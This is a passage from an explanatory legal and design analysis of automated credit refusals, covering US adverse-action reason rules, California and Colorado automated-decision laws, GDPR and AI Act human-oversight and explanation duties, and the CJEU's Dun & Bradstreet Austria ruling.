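That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, provides the detailed rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B, along with official commentary.

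A lender must tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses the application, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. An applicant who has to request the reasons has 60 days to do so, and the lender must answer within 30 days of the request. The rule applies whether a model, an employee or both made the decision, so the lender doesn't have to determine whether the decision was "solely automated", as it would under Article 22.

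The lender must give the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary also describes how to find the principal reasons in a points-based system. The lender calculates the average points for each factor among applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark, then identifies the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. Suppose the applicant scored 20 points for payment history, 30 for length of credit history and 45 for income, and the averages were 60, 45 and 50. The shortfalls are 40, 15 and 5, so payment history is the main reason, followed by length of credit history.

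The lender may instead compare the applicant with the average for all applicants. If those averages were 70, 85 and 60, the shortfalls would be 50, 55 and 15, and length of credit history would come first. The commentary allows both methods, and any other that produces substantially similar results. Two lenders could therefore both comply while giving the same person different main reasons for the same score.

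When a lender combines automatic refusals with human review, the reasons it must give depend on how the application was refused. One example is the lender that automatically refuses the 500 applications with the lowest scores and sends the other 1,500 to reviewers. For the 500, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the other 1,500 fall into a grey band where the score alone does not decide the outcome, the reasons for any refusal must come from both the score and the reviewer's assessment. The lender can write an accurate letter to those applicants only if the reviewer has recorded which parts of the file led to the refusal.

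The rule's main weakness is that the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant with a merged credit file who reads "delinquent credit obligations" will probably suspect a mistake, but one who reads "length of residence" may not know whether to dispute the figure, wait a year or apply elsewhere.

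The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) helps with the merged file. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report to notify the consumer and disclose any credit score used. The notice must also identify the agency that supplied the report and explain the consumer's rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. The agency then generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. Along with the score, the lender must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must still give the ECOA reasons, because these factors explain the agency's score and not the lender's refusal.

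A lender can also use a credit report to approve a loan on worse terms. Federal rules then generally require the lender either to give borrowers their credit score or to tell them that the report led to the worse terms. These rules therefore cover some costly approvals that a test limited to refusals would miss.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In 2022 and 2023 the Bureau issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders had to give the specific reasons for a refusal even if their model was too complicated to explain. In practice, this meant they could not use a model if it left them unable to identify those reasons.

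The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that a lender could not tick the closest reason on the checklist in the Bureau's sample forms if that reason was inaccurate. If a lender used a model and refused someone because of their profession, for instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just write "purchasing history".

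Industry lawyers objected to that level of detail. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2023) pointed out that the Bureau's own form uses much broader reasons, such as being unable to verify income. The criticism is fair about detail, since the commentary accepts a phrase as short as "length of residence". But a lender that refuses someone because of their profession and tells them their income was too low has given an inaccurate reason, however much detail the rule requires.

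The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents the Bureau withdrew that day. The Bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", as quoted by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025), but told its staff not to enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The withdrawal did not change the regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, even if an applicant would not see how a factor relates to repaying a loan, and it contains no exception for complex models. Private plaintiffs and other regulators can also enforce ECOA, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lender that relaxed its disclosure letters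 in May 2025 therefore reduced its legal risk with at most one regulator.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California regulates automated decisions through a privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which covers for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds. The state's privacy regulator adopted rules under the Act on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the ADMT duties.

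According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the definition of ADMT covers computer technology that uses personal information to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The duties apply when a business uses such technology for a significant decision, which, according to the payments news site PYMNTS, includes providing or denying lending services.

A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output without human involvement. Under the regulations, as summarised by the legal publisher Mondaq, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it in making the decision, and has the authority to change the result. The regulations also expect the reviewer to analyse any other relevant information, so an employee who reads only the score does not meet this standard.

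This closely resembles the EU authorities' guidance on meaningful involvement, but California put it into a binding regulation. Neither the guidance nor the regulation sets a minimum time per case.

A covered business must give people a notice before it uses the technology. According to the National Law Review, the notice must describe people's rights and explain the technology's specific purpose, how it processes personal information, how much the decision depends on its output, and what happens to people who opt out. The business can include this information in the privacy notice it already gives when it collects data, which is convenient but makes it easier to miss.

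People can then opt out, and the business must offer at least two ways to do so. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, the business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. That reviewer must understand the output and consider what the person submits.

For a lender covered by the rules, the choice between offering an opt-out and offering appeals makes a large difference to staffing. If one in twenty applicants opted out, employees would have to decide 500 of the 10,000 applications from the start, which would take about 83 hours a month at ten minutes each. If the lender offered appeals instead and one in twenty refused applicants used them, employees would have 100 cases to review, which would take only 50 hours a month even at half an hour each.

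Appeals are probably also better at correcting errors, because applicants can respond to a specific refusal and may send new evidence. But an opt-out protects people before the harm occurs, and only an opt-out helps someone who objects to being judged by a machine, whatever the result.

After a business makes a decision about a person, that person can also ask for information about it. The business must then explain why it used the technology, how the technology's logic applied to that person, and what part the output played in the result. Unlike the ECOA reasons, this explanation is required only on request. The business generally has 45 days to respond and can extend that to 90, so a person who wants to appeal should be able to do so without waiting for the explanation.

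### The exemption that removes most personal loans

Lending is on California's list of significant decisions, but the state's ADMT rules apply only to some credit. The CCPA exempts personal information already subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal financial privacy law that covers people who apply for loans for personal, family or household purposes, including those the lender refuses. For credit that isn't exempt, Mondaq's account of the rules for financial services describes the notices lenders must give before using ADMT to make a decision.

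An ordinary personal loan application therefore consists mostly or entirely of exempt data, and the California regulations cannot go further than the statute that authorizes them. The CCPA separately exempts much of the use of credit reports, to the extent that the FCRA regulates it. So in California, our lender may not have to give its 2,000 refused applicants an ADMT notice, opt-out or appeal, even if no employee sees their files.

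The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act does not cover business credit, but the CCPA can protect the personal data of a sole trader who applies for a business loan. The lender would probably have to comply with the ADMT rules for that application, although the credit report may remain exempt. The lender should therefore record the purpose of each loan before deciding which notice to show.

### Colorado, and the federal effort against state laws

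Colorado took a broader approach in May 2024, when it enacted SB 24-205. The law would have required organisations using AI for important decisions to give reasons for adverse ones, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. They would also have had to assess their systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Businesses objected to the cost, and the legislature postponed the start date to June 2026.

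Colorado's legislature replaced its earlier law in the 2026 session, before that law took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027 and drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. It still requires notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, correction of inaccurate data, and human review as far as commercially reasonable. It covers technology that materially influences a decision, so it may still apply to a lender that uses a careful human reviewer, whereas California's rules would not. A lender with applicants in Colorado should also check how the new law treats institutions that federal credit and privacy laws already regulate.

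The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against that law.

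However, an executive order cannot displace a state law. Only Congress or a court can, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A business covered by California's rules would take a considerable risk by ignoring the January deadline in the hope of federal intervention.

### The same refusal in California and the EU

Suppose the lender's model refuses three applicants without human involvement. Two live in Los Angeles. One of them applied for a personal loan, and the other, a sole trader, applied for a small-business loan. The third applicant applied for a personal loan in Munich.

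| | Personal loan, Los Angeles | Sole trader's loan, Los Angeles, from January 2027 | Personal loan, Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to automate | Not needed | Not needed | Contractual necessity, a law or explicit consent |
| Notice that a model is involved | No general duty; the lender must disclose a credit score it used | Before the lender uses the model | Required under the GDPR |
| Explanation | Specific principal reasons | Specific principal reasons, plus the model's logic on request | Meaningful information about the logic; usually also an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act |
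| Human review | Not required | An opt-out or an appeal to a human | On request, if the lender relies on a contract or consent |

The personal loan applicant in Los Angeles has the weakest claim to human involvement but a fairly good claim to an explanation. The lender must give specific reasons, and decades of official commentary describe how to choose them. The lender in Munich must explain more, including the model's role, but the standard of "meaningful information" gives its designers less guidance.

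If an employee with real influence decides all three applications, the sole trader loses the California rights to notice, opt-out and appeal, and the applicant in Munich loses the protection of Article 22. Both applicants in Los Angeles must still receive the principal reasons for the refusal, and Article 86 can still entitle the applicant in Munich to an explanation.

Suppose the model refused each of them because of a merged credit file. The applicant in Munich can send the lender proof of the error and ask a person to reconsider, provided the lender relied on a contract or consent. The sole trader can do the same if the lender chose to offer appeals. The applicant who wanted a personal loan in Los Angeles has to dispute the report with the credit agency. Once the agency has corrected it, the applicant will probably have to apply again, because the lender has no general duty to reopen the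 refusal.

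## Turning legal wording into interface requirements

Article 22 of the GDPR can give the refused applicant in Munich a right to a human reviewer, but it does not mention a page, a form or a button. Someone has to turn that right into requirements that a developer can build from and a tester can check.

### Seven questions for each provision

A designer can work through a legal provision by asking who must act, what triggers the duty, what that party must provide, to whom, when, in what form, and how to check that it was done. The law usually answers the first few questions, and the designer must answer the rest. Recording which answers come from the legal text helps the team see which ones it can change later without asking a lawyer.

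A requirement is useful only if testers can observe whether a system meets it. Two testers working separately on the same system should reach the same judgment. "The reviewer can easily override the score" fails this test because the testers may disagree about what is easy. They should agree on "The reviewer can change a refusal to an approval from the open file, and the applicant's letter then shows the approval." A team can try out a requirement by having two testers judge the same ten screens against it. Two testers guessing at random would agree on about five, so if they agree on only six, the requirement needs rewriting.

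A requirement can be easy for testers to agree on and still protect nobody. For example, two testers will agree on whether a button is blue. Each requirement should therefore stay linked to the provision it serves, so that someone can ask whether meeting it would help the people the provision is for.

The table applies the questions to two clauses of Article 14 of the AI Act, which sets the requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems.

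| Question | Stopping the system, Article 14(4)(e) | Awareness of automation bias, Article 14(4)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The provider, which may leave some measures to the deployer | The same |
| What triggers the duty? | Supplying a high-risk system | The same |
| What must they provide? | A stop button or similar procedure | Whatever enables people to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output |
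| To whom? | The people assigned to oversight | The same |
| When? | While the system is in use | The same |
| In what form? | The designer chooses, for example a button on the supervisor's screen | The designer chooses, for example training, a warning or practice cases |
| What would show it was done? | Someone presses the button and no more decisions go out | Nothing shows awareness directly |

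### Article 14, clause by clause

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The stop control is the easiest to convert. Suppose a data feed fails and the lender's model starts refusing everyone. The requirement could be that, within 60 seconds of an employee pressing stop, the model issues no new decisions, no refusal letters go out, and every unfinished application appears in a list for staff. Two testers timing the system would agree on whether it passes.

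The system must come to a halt in a safe state, and the only difficult word is "safe". For the lender, holding applications is safer than refusing them, although an applicant could still lose a house because of the delay. Switching off an insulin pump could be dangerous. But once the provider has decided what the safe state is, a tester can check that the system reaches it.

The requirement on overriding also converts well into interface functions. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act does not define these verbs, but a lender could reasonably build a separate function for each. A reviewer would disregard the score by deciding on other evidence, override it by changing a recommended refusal before the letter goes out, and reverse it by undoing a refusal the applicant has already received. Reversing takes the most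 work to build, since the software has to send a new letter and correct every record the refusal changed.

The clause also applies "in any particular situation". Software that locks the outcome for every applicant with a score below 400 would therefore seem to fail, even if reviewers could override all the other cases. A tester can look for such locks, but would find it much harder to test whether reviewers feel free to use the control, for instance when their manager questions every override.

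The first item on the list is understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. The interface can support monitoring with an alert for unusually high numbers of refusals. The lender's model normally refuses 20% of applicants, so 500 applications should produce about 100 refusals, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 82 and 118. Chance would almost never trigger an alert set at 130. For limitations, the screen could explain that the model treats the credit file as accurate and cannot detect when a file combines two people's records. It could also mark files containing two dates of birth.

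Displaying a limitation does not mean that the reviewer understands it. Understanding is a mental state, but the lender can test it by asking questions that have right answers. The lender can also test whether overseers correctly interpret the output, which is another requirement. For example, if a score of 540 means that 12 in 100 similar borrowers missed payments, the lender can ask a reviewer what 540 means.

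Awareness of automation bias is harder to test. A reviewer can correctly define automation bias in a quiz and then approve the next 50 refusals without reading them. Two testers could agree that a permanent warning appears at the top of the screen, but they would not learn from it whether the reviewer is still aware of the bias late in the day. As worded, the clause also requires only that the provider enable awareness of a "possible tendency", not that reviewers resist it.

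Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a more useful test, which it calls a "forced error" mode. The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer records whether its staff notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because an undetected error in live use could harm a real person. The test measures behaviour instead of awareness, and behaviour is probably what the lawmakers cared about. However, reviewers who know they are in a test may be more alert than usual.

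### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or identify one that is appropriate for the deployer to implement. Either way, the provider has to work out the measure before it supplies the system, so a company selling scoring software cannot simply tell lenders to arrange suitable oversight.

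A sensible split of the work depends on what each company controls. The seller can build the stop button, the override and the log, but it doesn't know how many files a lender gives each reviewer. The lender does, but it usually can't add a reversal function to someone else's software. Some measures need both companies. In AESIA's scheme, for example, the provider builds the forced error mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training, then analyses the results.

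It causes problems when the seller describes its half vaguely. A lender with two reviewers will probably decide that two is enough if the instructions ask only for "adequate staffing". With a limit of 40 files per reviewer per day, the lender can work out that it needs a third reviewer, because 2,000 refusals over 20 working days would give each of the two 50 files a day.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, finds the Act unclear about the specific duties of organisations that use AI systems. The criticism is fair for a lender that buys its software, because Article 14 mainly addresses the provider and the lender depends on what the provider passes on. Even a lender that builds its own model can use the split between provider and user duties to decide which tasks belong to the software team and which to the managers who run the review.

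### Human oversight and a human inside each decision

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act require different things, so a reviewer who signs off every refusal does not necessarily meet both. Baum and Laux (2026) explain why in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They describe a human in the loop as someone who must contribute before any decision is issued, and a human on the loop as someone who can step in to change or stop a system that runs by itself.

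People commonly read Article 22 as requiring a person to review each decision before it takes effect, while Article 14 requires someone who can correct the system. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can halt the model may satisfy Article 14, but every refusal the model issues in the meantime is still solely automated.

Suppose the lender holds each day's refusal letters until five o'clock so that a supervisor can pull any that look wrong, then sends the rest. On Baum and Laux's definitions this is still a switch, because the supervisor has a veto but the process does not need approval. The delay is useful because the supervisor can stop a mistaken refusal before it reaches the applicant, whereas a weekly audit can only improve later decisions. But the lender would probably still fall under Article 22, because no human does anything with most of the letters.

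When a decision requires a reviewer's signature, it cannot proceed without them, even if they sign without reading. Baum and Laux accept this, but argue that being in the right position is typically necessary for effective oversight and not sufficient. People also need the capacity, information and authority to use that position. This fits the Amsterdam court's treatment of Uber, whose risk team had the right place on the organisation chart, which was not enough.

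The same employee can have both roles, which Baum and Laux treat as a design problem. An employee who approves files in the morning may find it hard to notice in the afternoon that the reviewers are approving too many. The lender could assign the monitoring to someone else, or at least show the employee figures that can't be seen in individual files.

AESIA is stricter than the Act. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many, and it is wary of systems that act first and allow correction later. For the lender, that could mean checking all 10,000 applications. Article 14 only requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the lender has good grounds for reviewing refusals more closely than approvals.

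### Words that name features and words that set standards

Throughout these laws, some words name a feature that is either there or missing, such as a stop button, while others set a standard of quality that someone has to judge in context, such as awareness of bias.

| Legal wording | Where it appears | What it gives the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Informing people that they are subject to a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 26(11) | A feature: the notice |
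| The controller's contact details | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | A feature: a contact point |
| "disregard, override or reverse" | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | A feature: controls that change the outcome |
| Human intervention | GDPR, Article 22(3) | A feature, the route to a person; and a standard, because that person must have real influence |
| "meaningful information about the logic involved" | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | A standard: what the applicant can understand and do with it |
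| "effectively overseen" | AI Act, Article 14(1) | A standard: how well overseers notice and correct problems |
| "appropriate and proportionate" | AI Act, Article 14(4) | A standard: the size of the risk against the burden of the measure |

Designers will naturally start with the features, because these fit easily into a project plan, but they risk stopping there. A lender can have a notice, a contact address and an override button, and still refuse the applicant with the merged file because the reviewer had only two minutes to consider the case.

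Vague wording has advantages. Article 14 covers credit scoring, student admissions and some medical devices, and one fixed rule would be wrong for most of them. Even within the lender, a ten-minute review would be too long for a form with a missing signature and perhaps too short for a disputed credit file. Fixed rules also encourage superficial compliance. If the law required ten minutes per file, some reviewers would leave the file open for ten minutes and do something else.

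Article 14 contains one precise number. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces, before a deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. A tester can easily check that two people confirmed a match, but both may have only glanced at it.

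The case against vague wording is that designers cannot tell when they have done enough. A company may find out only when a regulator disagrees, after people have been harmed. Uber received its fine in 2026 for deactivations that began in 2018. Vague wording also lets a careless company call almost any review meaningful. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the problem this creates for testers. Checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments with real overseers take more resources and depend on the context.

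None of this means that the law should replace "effective" with a number. But the lender can and should choose one for itself.

The lender could, for instance, define effective review as catching half of the mistaken refusals while staying below the break-even rate of one wrong reversal in eighteen. It should write down its reasons and revise the figures when it has better data. The definition would not bind a court, but it would give a regulator something specific to examine and the designers a target.

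### The draft technical standard on human oversight

The EU makes such wording more specific through technical standards, which set out detailed requirements. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the AI Act. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard, systems that follow it gain a legal presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

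A single draft originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group had sent this draft to the Commission. The drafters later split it, and by July Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed three parts, all still under development.

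The part on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is already a helpful list for designers. It has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state. Other clauses cover reaction times, overload, and the conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer.

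The draft also separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it. This distinction is promising because a test produces something two people can observe. Its usefulness will depend on whether the final clause sets a pass mark or lets the provider set one. The draft is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so a lender that buys its model will find it less useful. DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy.

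Committees write these documents through drafts, written comments and meetings. ETUC's account of the process includes requests for reconsideration and several days of discussion, but no trials in which reviewers use an interface. The standard will therefore reflect what the participants could agree on, and a lender would still have to test its own interface.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is a rough guide to how long the human oversight standard may take. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard supporting the Act. Its draft had drawn 1,288 comments and too little support when comments closed at the end of January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it still became a harmonised standard on 14 October. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would be ready around June 2027, about six months before the duties it supports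 begin to apply.

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft standard that wins enough support at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first published version may contain problems already raised in the comments.

During the negotiations on the Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. This objection has little force for a stop button, which is an ordinary engineering problem, but more for defining "effective", because the definition determines how much protection people get. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*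 (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

Under Article 96 of the Act, the Commission must also write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including those in Article 14. Designers can use the guidelines to learn how the Commission interprets the law, but following them does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Data protection by design and published mappings

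Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, already applies. It requires the controller to build the necessary safeguards into its processing, both when it chooses how to process the data and while it does so. For the lender, this means planning the route to a human reviewer while designing the model, rather than adding a contact email after someone complains. The article does not name any interface features, and what it requires depends on cost, risk and the state of the art.

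In its 2020 guidelines on Article 25, the European Data Protection Board suggests that controllers choose performance indicators, such as response times or the number of complaints, to show that their measures work. The Article 25 duty currently applies only to controllers, but in April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the European Union proposed extending it to processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf. The change could affect a seller that hosts the lender's scoring software.

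AESIA's guide, which came out of Spain's pilot scheme for testing AI under regulatory supervision, is the closest thing to a ready-made conversion table. It assigns measures to each clause of Article 14 and names the party responsible. To help people interpret the output, for example, it recommends moving from general information to the particular case, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which show what change in the inputs would have changed the result. For overrides, it recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. The lender could use that record to find reviewers who never disagree with the model.

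The guide is not binding. Its two worked examples, a benefits system and an insulin pump, are invented, and it reports no tests with users. It also tends to turn requirements back into paperwork. Its documentation list has 32 entries, and the entry for forced errors lists manuals describing the function. A provider could supply the manuals without anyone recording how many errors the reviewers caught.

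In the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) derived an evaluation framework from regulation and design theory. Its five parts are user contracts and training, interface design, the organisation of information, support for human judgement, and responsibility. Narayanan applied it to eight tools that help people with little expertise build models, using hiring as the setting. Most of the tools gave users no meaningful way to override or adjust decisions about fairness. Narayanan used expert audits and walkthroughs that simulated non-expert users. These methods can identify a missing control but cannot show how real recruiters would use one.

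In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) built a system that writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. Automatic checks look for text that is hard to read or contradicts the medical data, and any text that fails goes to a human reviewer before release. A log links each requirement to the evidence, the reason for the review and the reviewer's explanation. The researchers report no user study but list one among their next steps.

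A lender could copy that log without the rest of the system. If the requirement to mark conflicting dates of birth had its own number, every file that triggered it would record that number with the reviewer's decision and reasons. An auditor could then count how many merged credit files the software had marked and how many the lender had refused anyway.

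## Establishing what people must be told, and when

A log of decisions helps an auditor, but refused applicants see only what the lender sends them. The lender must provide some of that information before the decision, some with it, and some only when the applicant asks.

### Before, with and after the decision

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR govern what the lender must disclose in advance. Article 13 covers data that applicants supply, such as the income they enter on the form, and the lender must inform them when it collects the data. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a credit file, and the lender usually has up to a month to inform applicants, or until it first writes to them if that is sooner. For solely automated decisions, both articles require the lender to tell applicants that the decision is automated and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved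 and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. An online lender may fetch the credit file and refuse the loan within a minute, so it should put all this information on the application page.

No article of the GDPR expressly requires a lender to give reasons in a refusal letter, whereas an American lender must either give them or explain how to request them. For consumer loans, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, fills part of this gap. Article 18 requires a lender that used automated processing to tell refused applicants without delay that it did so, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If the refusal is based on a search of a credit database, Article 19 requires the lender to identify the database and disclose the result, so the applicant with the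 merged file would at least know where to look for the error.

Afterwards, the applicant can request an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14. The lender has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. Article 86 of the AI Act sets no deadline.

| Moment | Source | Who owes it | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller | The existence of solely automated decisions, their logic, significance and consequences |
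| Before the decision, in practice | AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | The deployer | The fact that a high-risk system is in use |
| With a refusal | Consumer Credit Directive, Articles 18 and 19 | The lender | The use of automated processing, the right to a human assessment, how to contest, and any database result behind the refusal |
| On request | GDPR, Article 15 | The controller | The same information as in Articles 13 and 14, applied to this person, and a copy of their data |
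| On request | AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

If people have to request an explanation, few will get one. Suppose that 100 of the lender's 2,000 refused applicants ask. If the 200 who were refused by mistake are no more likely to ask than the rest, only about ten of them will get an explanation. The lender should include the main reasons in every refusal letter, even where the law lets it wait for a request. The letters would reach all 200, and the lender has to be able to produce those reasons anyway.

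### The dispute over a right to explanation

For almost a decade, lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about whether applicants could demand the reasons they were refused or only a general explanation of how the model works.

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation, because it requires meaningful information about the logic involved. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, for instance whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

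Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works from an explanation of a particular decision, and found a right only to the first. On this reading, the applicant could learn that unpaid debts lower scores, but not that an unpaid card had led to their own rejection.

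Wachter and colleagues started from Article 22(3), whose list of safeguards does not include explanation. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, and a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The European Parliament had proposed putting explanation in the article, but the final text left it out, which suggests the omission was deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 could not supply the right, because they apply when a controller collects data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so Wachter and colleagues read it as equally general.

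The argument is weakest where it moves from Articles 13 and 14 to Article 15. An applicant can use Article 15 after being refused, when the lender has a result to explain, so the same wording can require the lender to tell the applicant more than it does in Articles 13 and 14.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is probably not a technical expert, and should therefore help that person exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that one can separate a system's general workings so neatly from its particular decisions. Suppose the lender's model subtracts 90 points for an unpaid debt and refuses anyone below 500. An applicant who knows all the rules, and whose other data add up to 560, can work out that the debt lowered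 the score to 470 and caused the refusal.

Applicants can use general information about a simple scorecard to work out why they were refused. If the model combines hundreds of inputs, hardly any applicant could do the calculation, so general information explains the refusal only if the lender does the calculation for them.

Some later writers infer a right to explanation from Article 22 itself. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) argues that a right to challenge a decision suggests an implicit right to have it explained. Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about the drafting history, but it is hard to see how the applicant could contest a refusal without knowing what caused it.

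### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

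In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h). The agency disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

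On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The Court called this "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It relied heavily on the purpose of Article 15, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It also cited Recital 71 to support its reading of Article 15, which, unlike the recital, is binding. For solely automated decisions, the ruling settles the dispute against Wachter and colleagues.

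The words "actually applied" meant that the agency had to explain any difference between how it profiled CK and what it had described to her. The lender should therefore store the score, the inputs and the model version when it refuses an application. If it reruns an updated model a month later, it may explain a result that the applicant never received.

Neither the formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would have been enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The controller must provide such an explanation even if the model is complicated. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* questions whether this interpretation helps consumers. The doubt is reasonable, since a consumer organisation might find errors in a formula that CK could not follow. But the court rejected the "mere communication" of a formula, which leaves room for disclosing the formula alongside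 a plain explanation.

A list of inputs would not be enough either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how.

For profiling, the Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could write that the applicant scored 470 with the unpaid card and would have scored 560 without it, against a pass mark of 500. The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, so *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, overstates the ruling when it presents this as part of what controllers must explain.

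Even a good explanation of this kind does not reveal that the card belonged to someone else. The applicant needs to see the entry itself, with its date and source. The Court noted that another part of Article 15 gives people access to their data so that they can check it. The lender's answer should include both the explanation and the entry.

### Trade secrets and the Austrian follow-up

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

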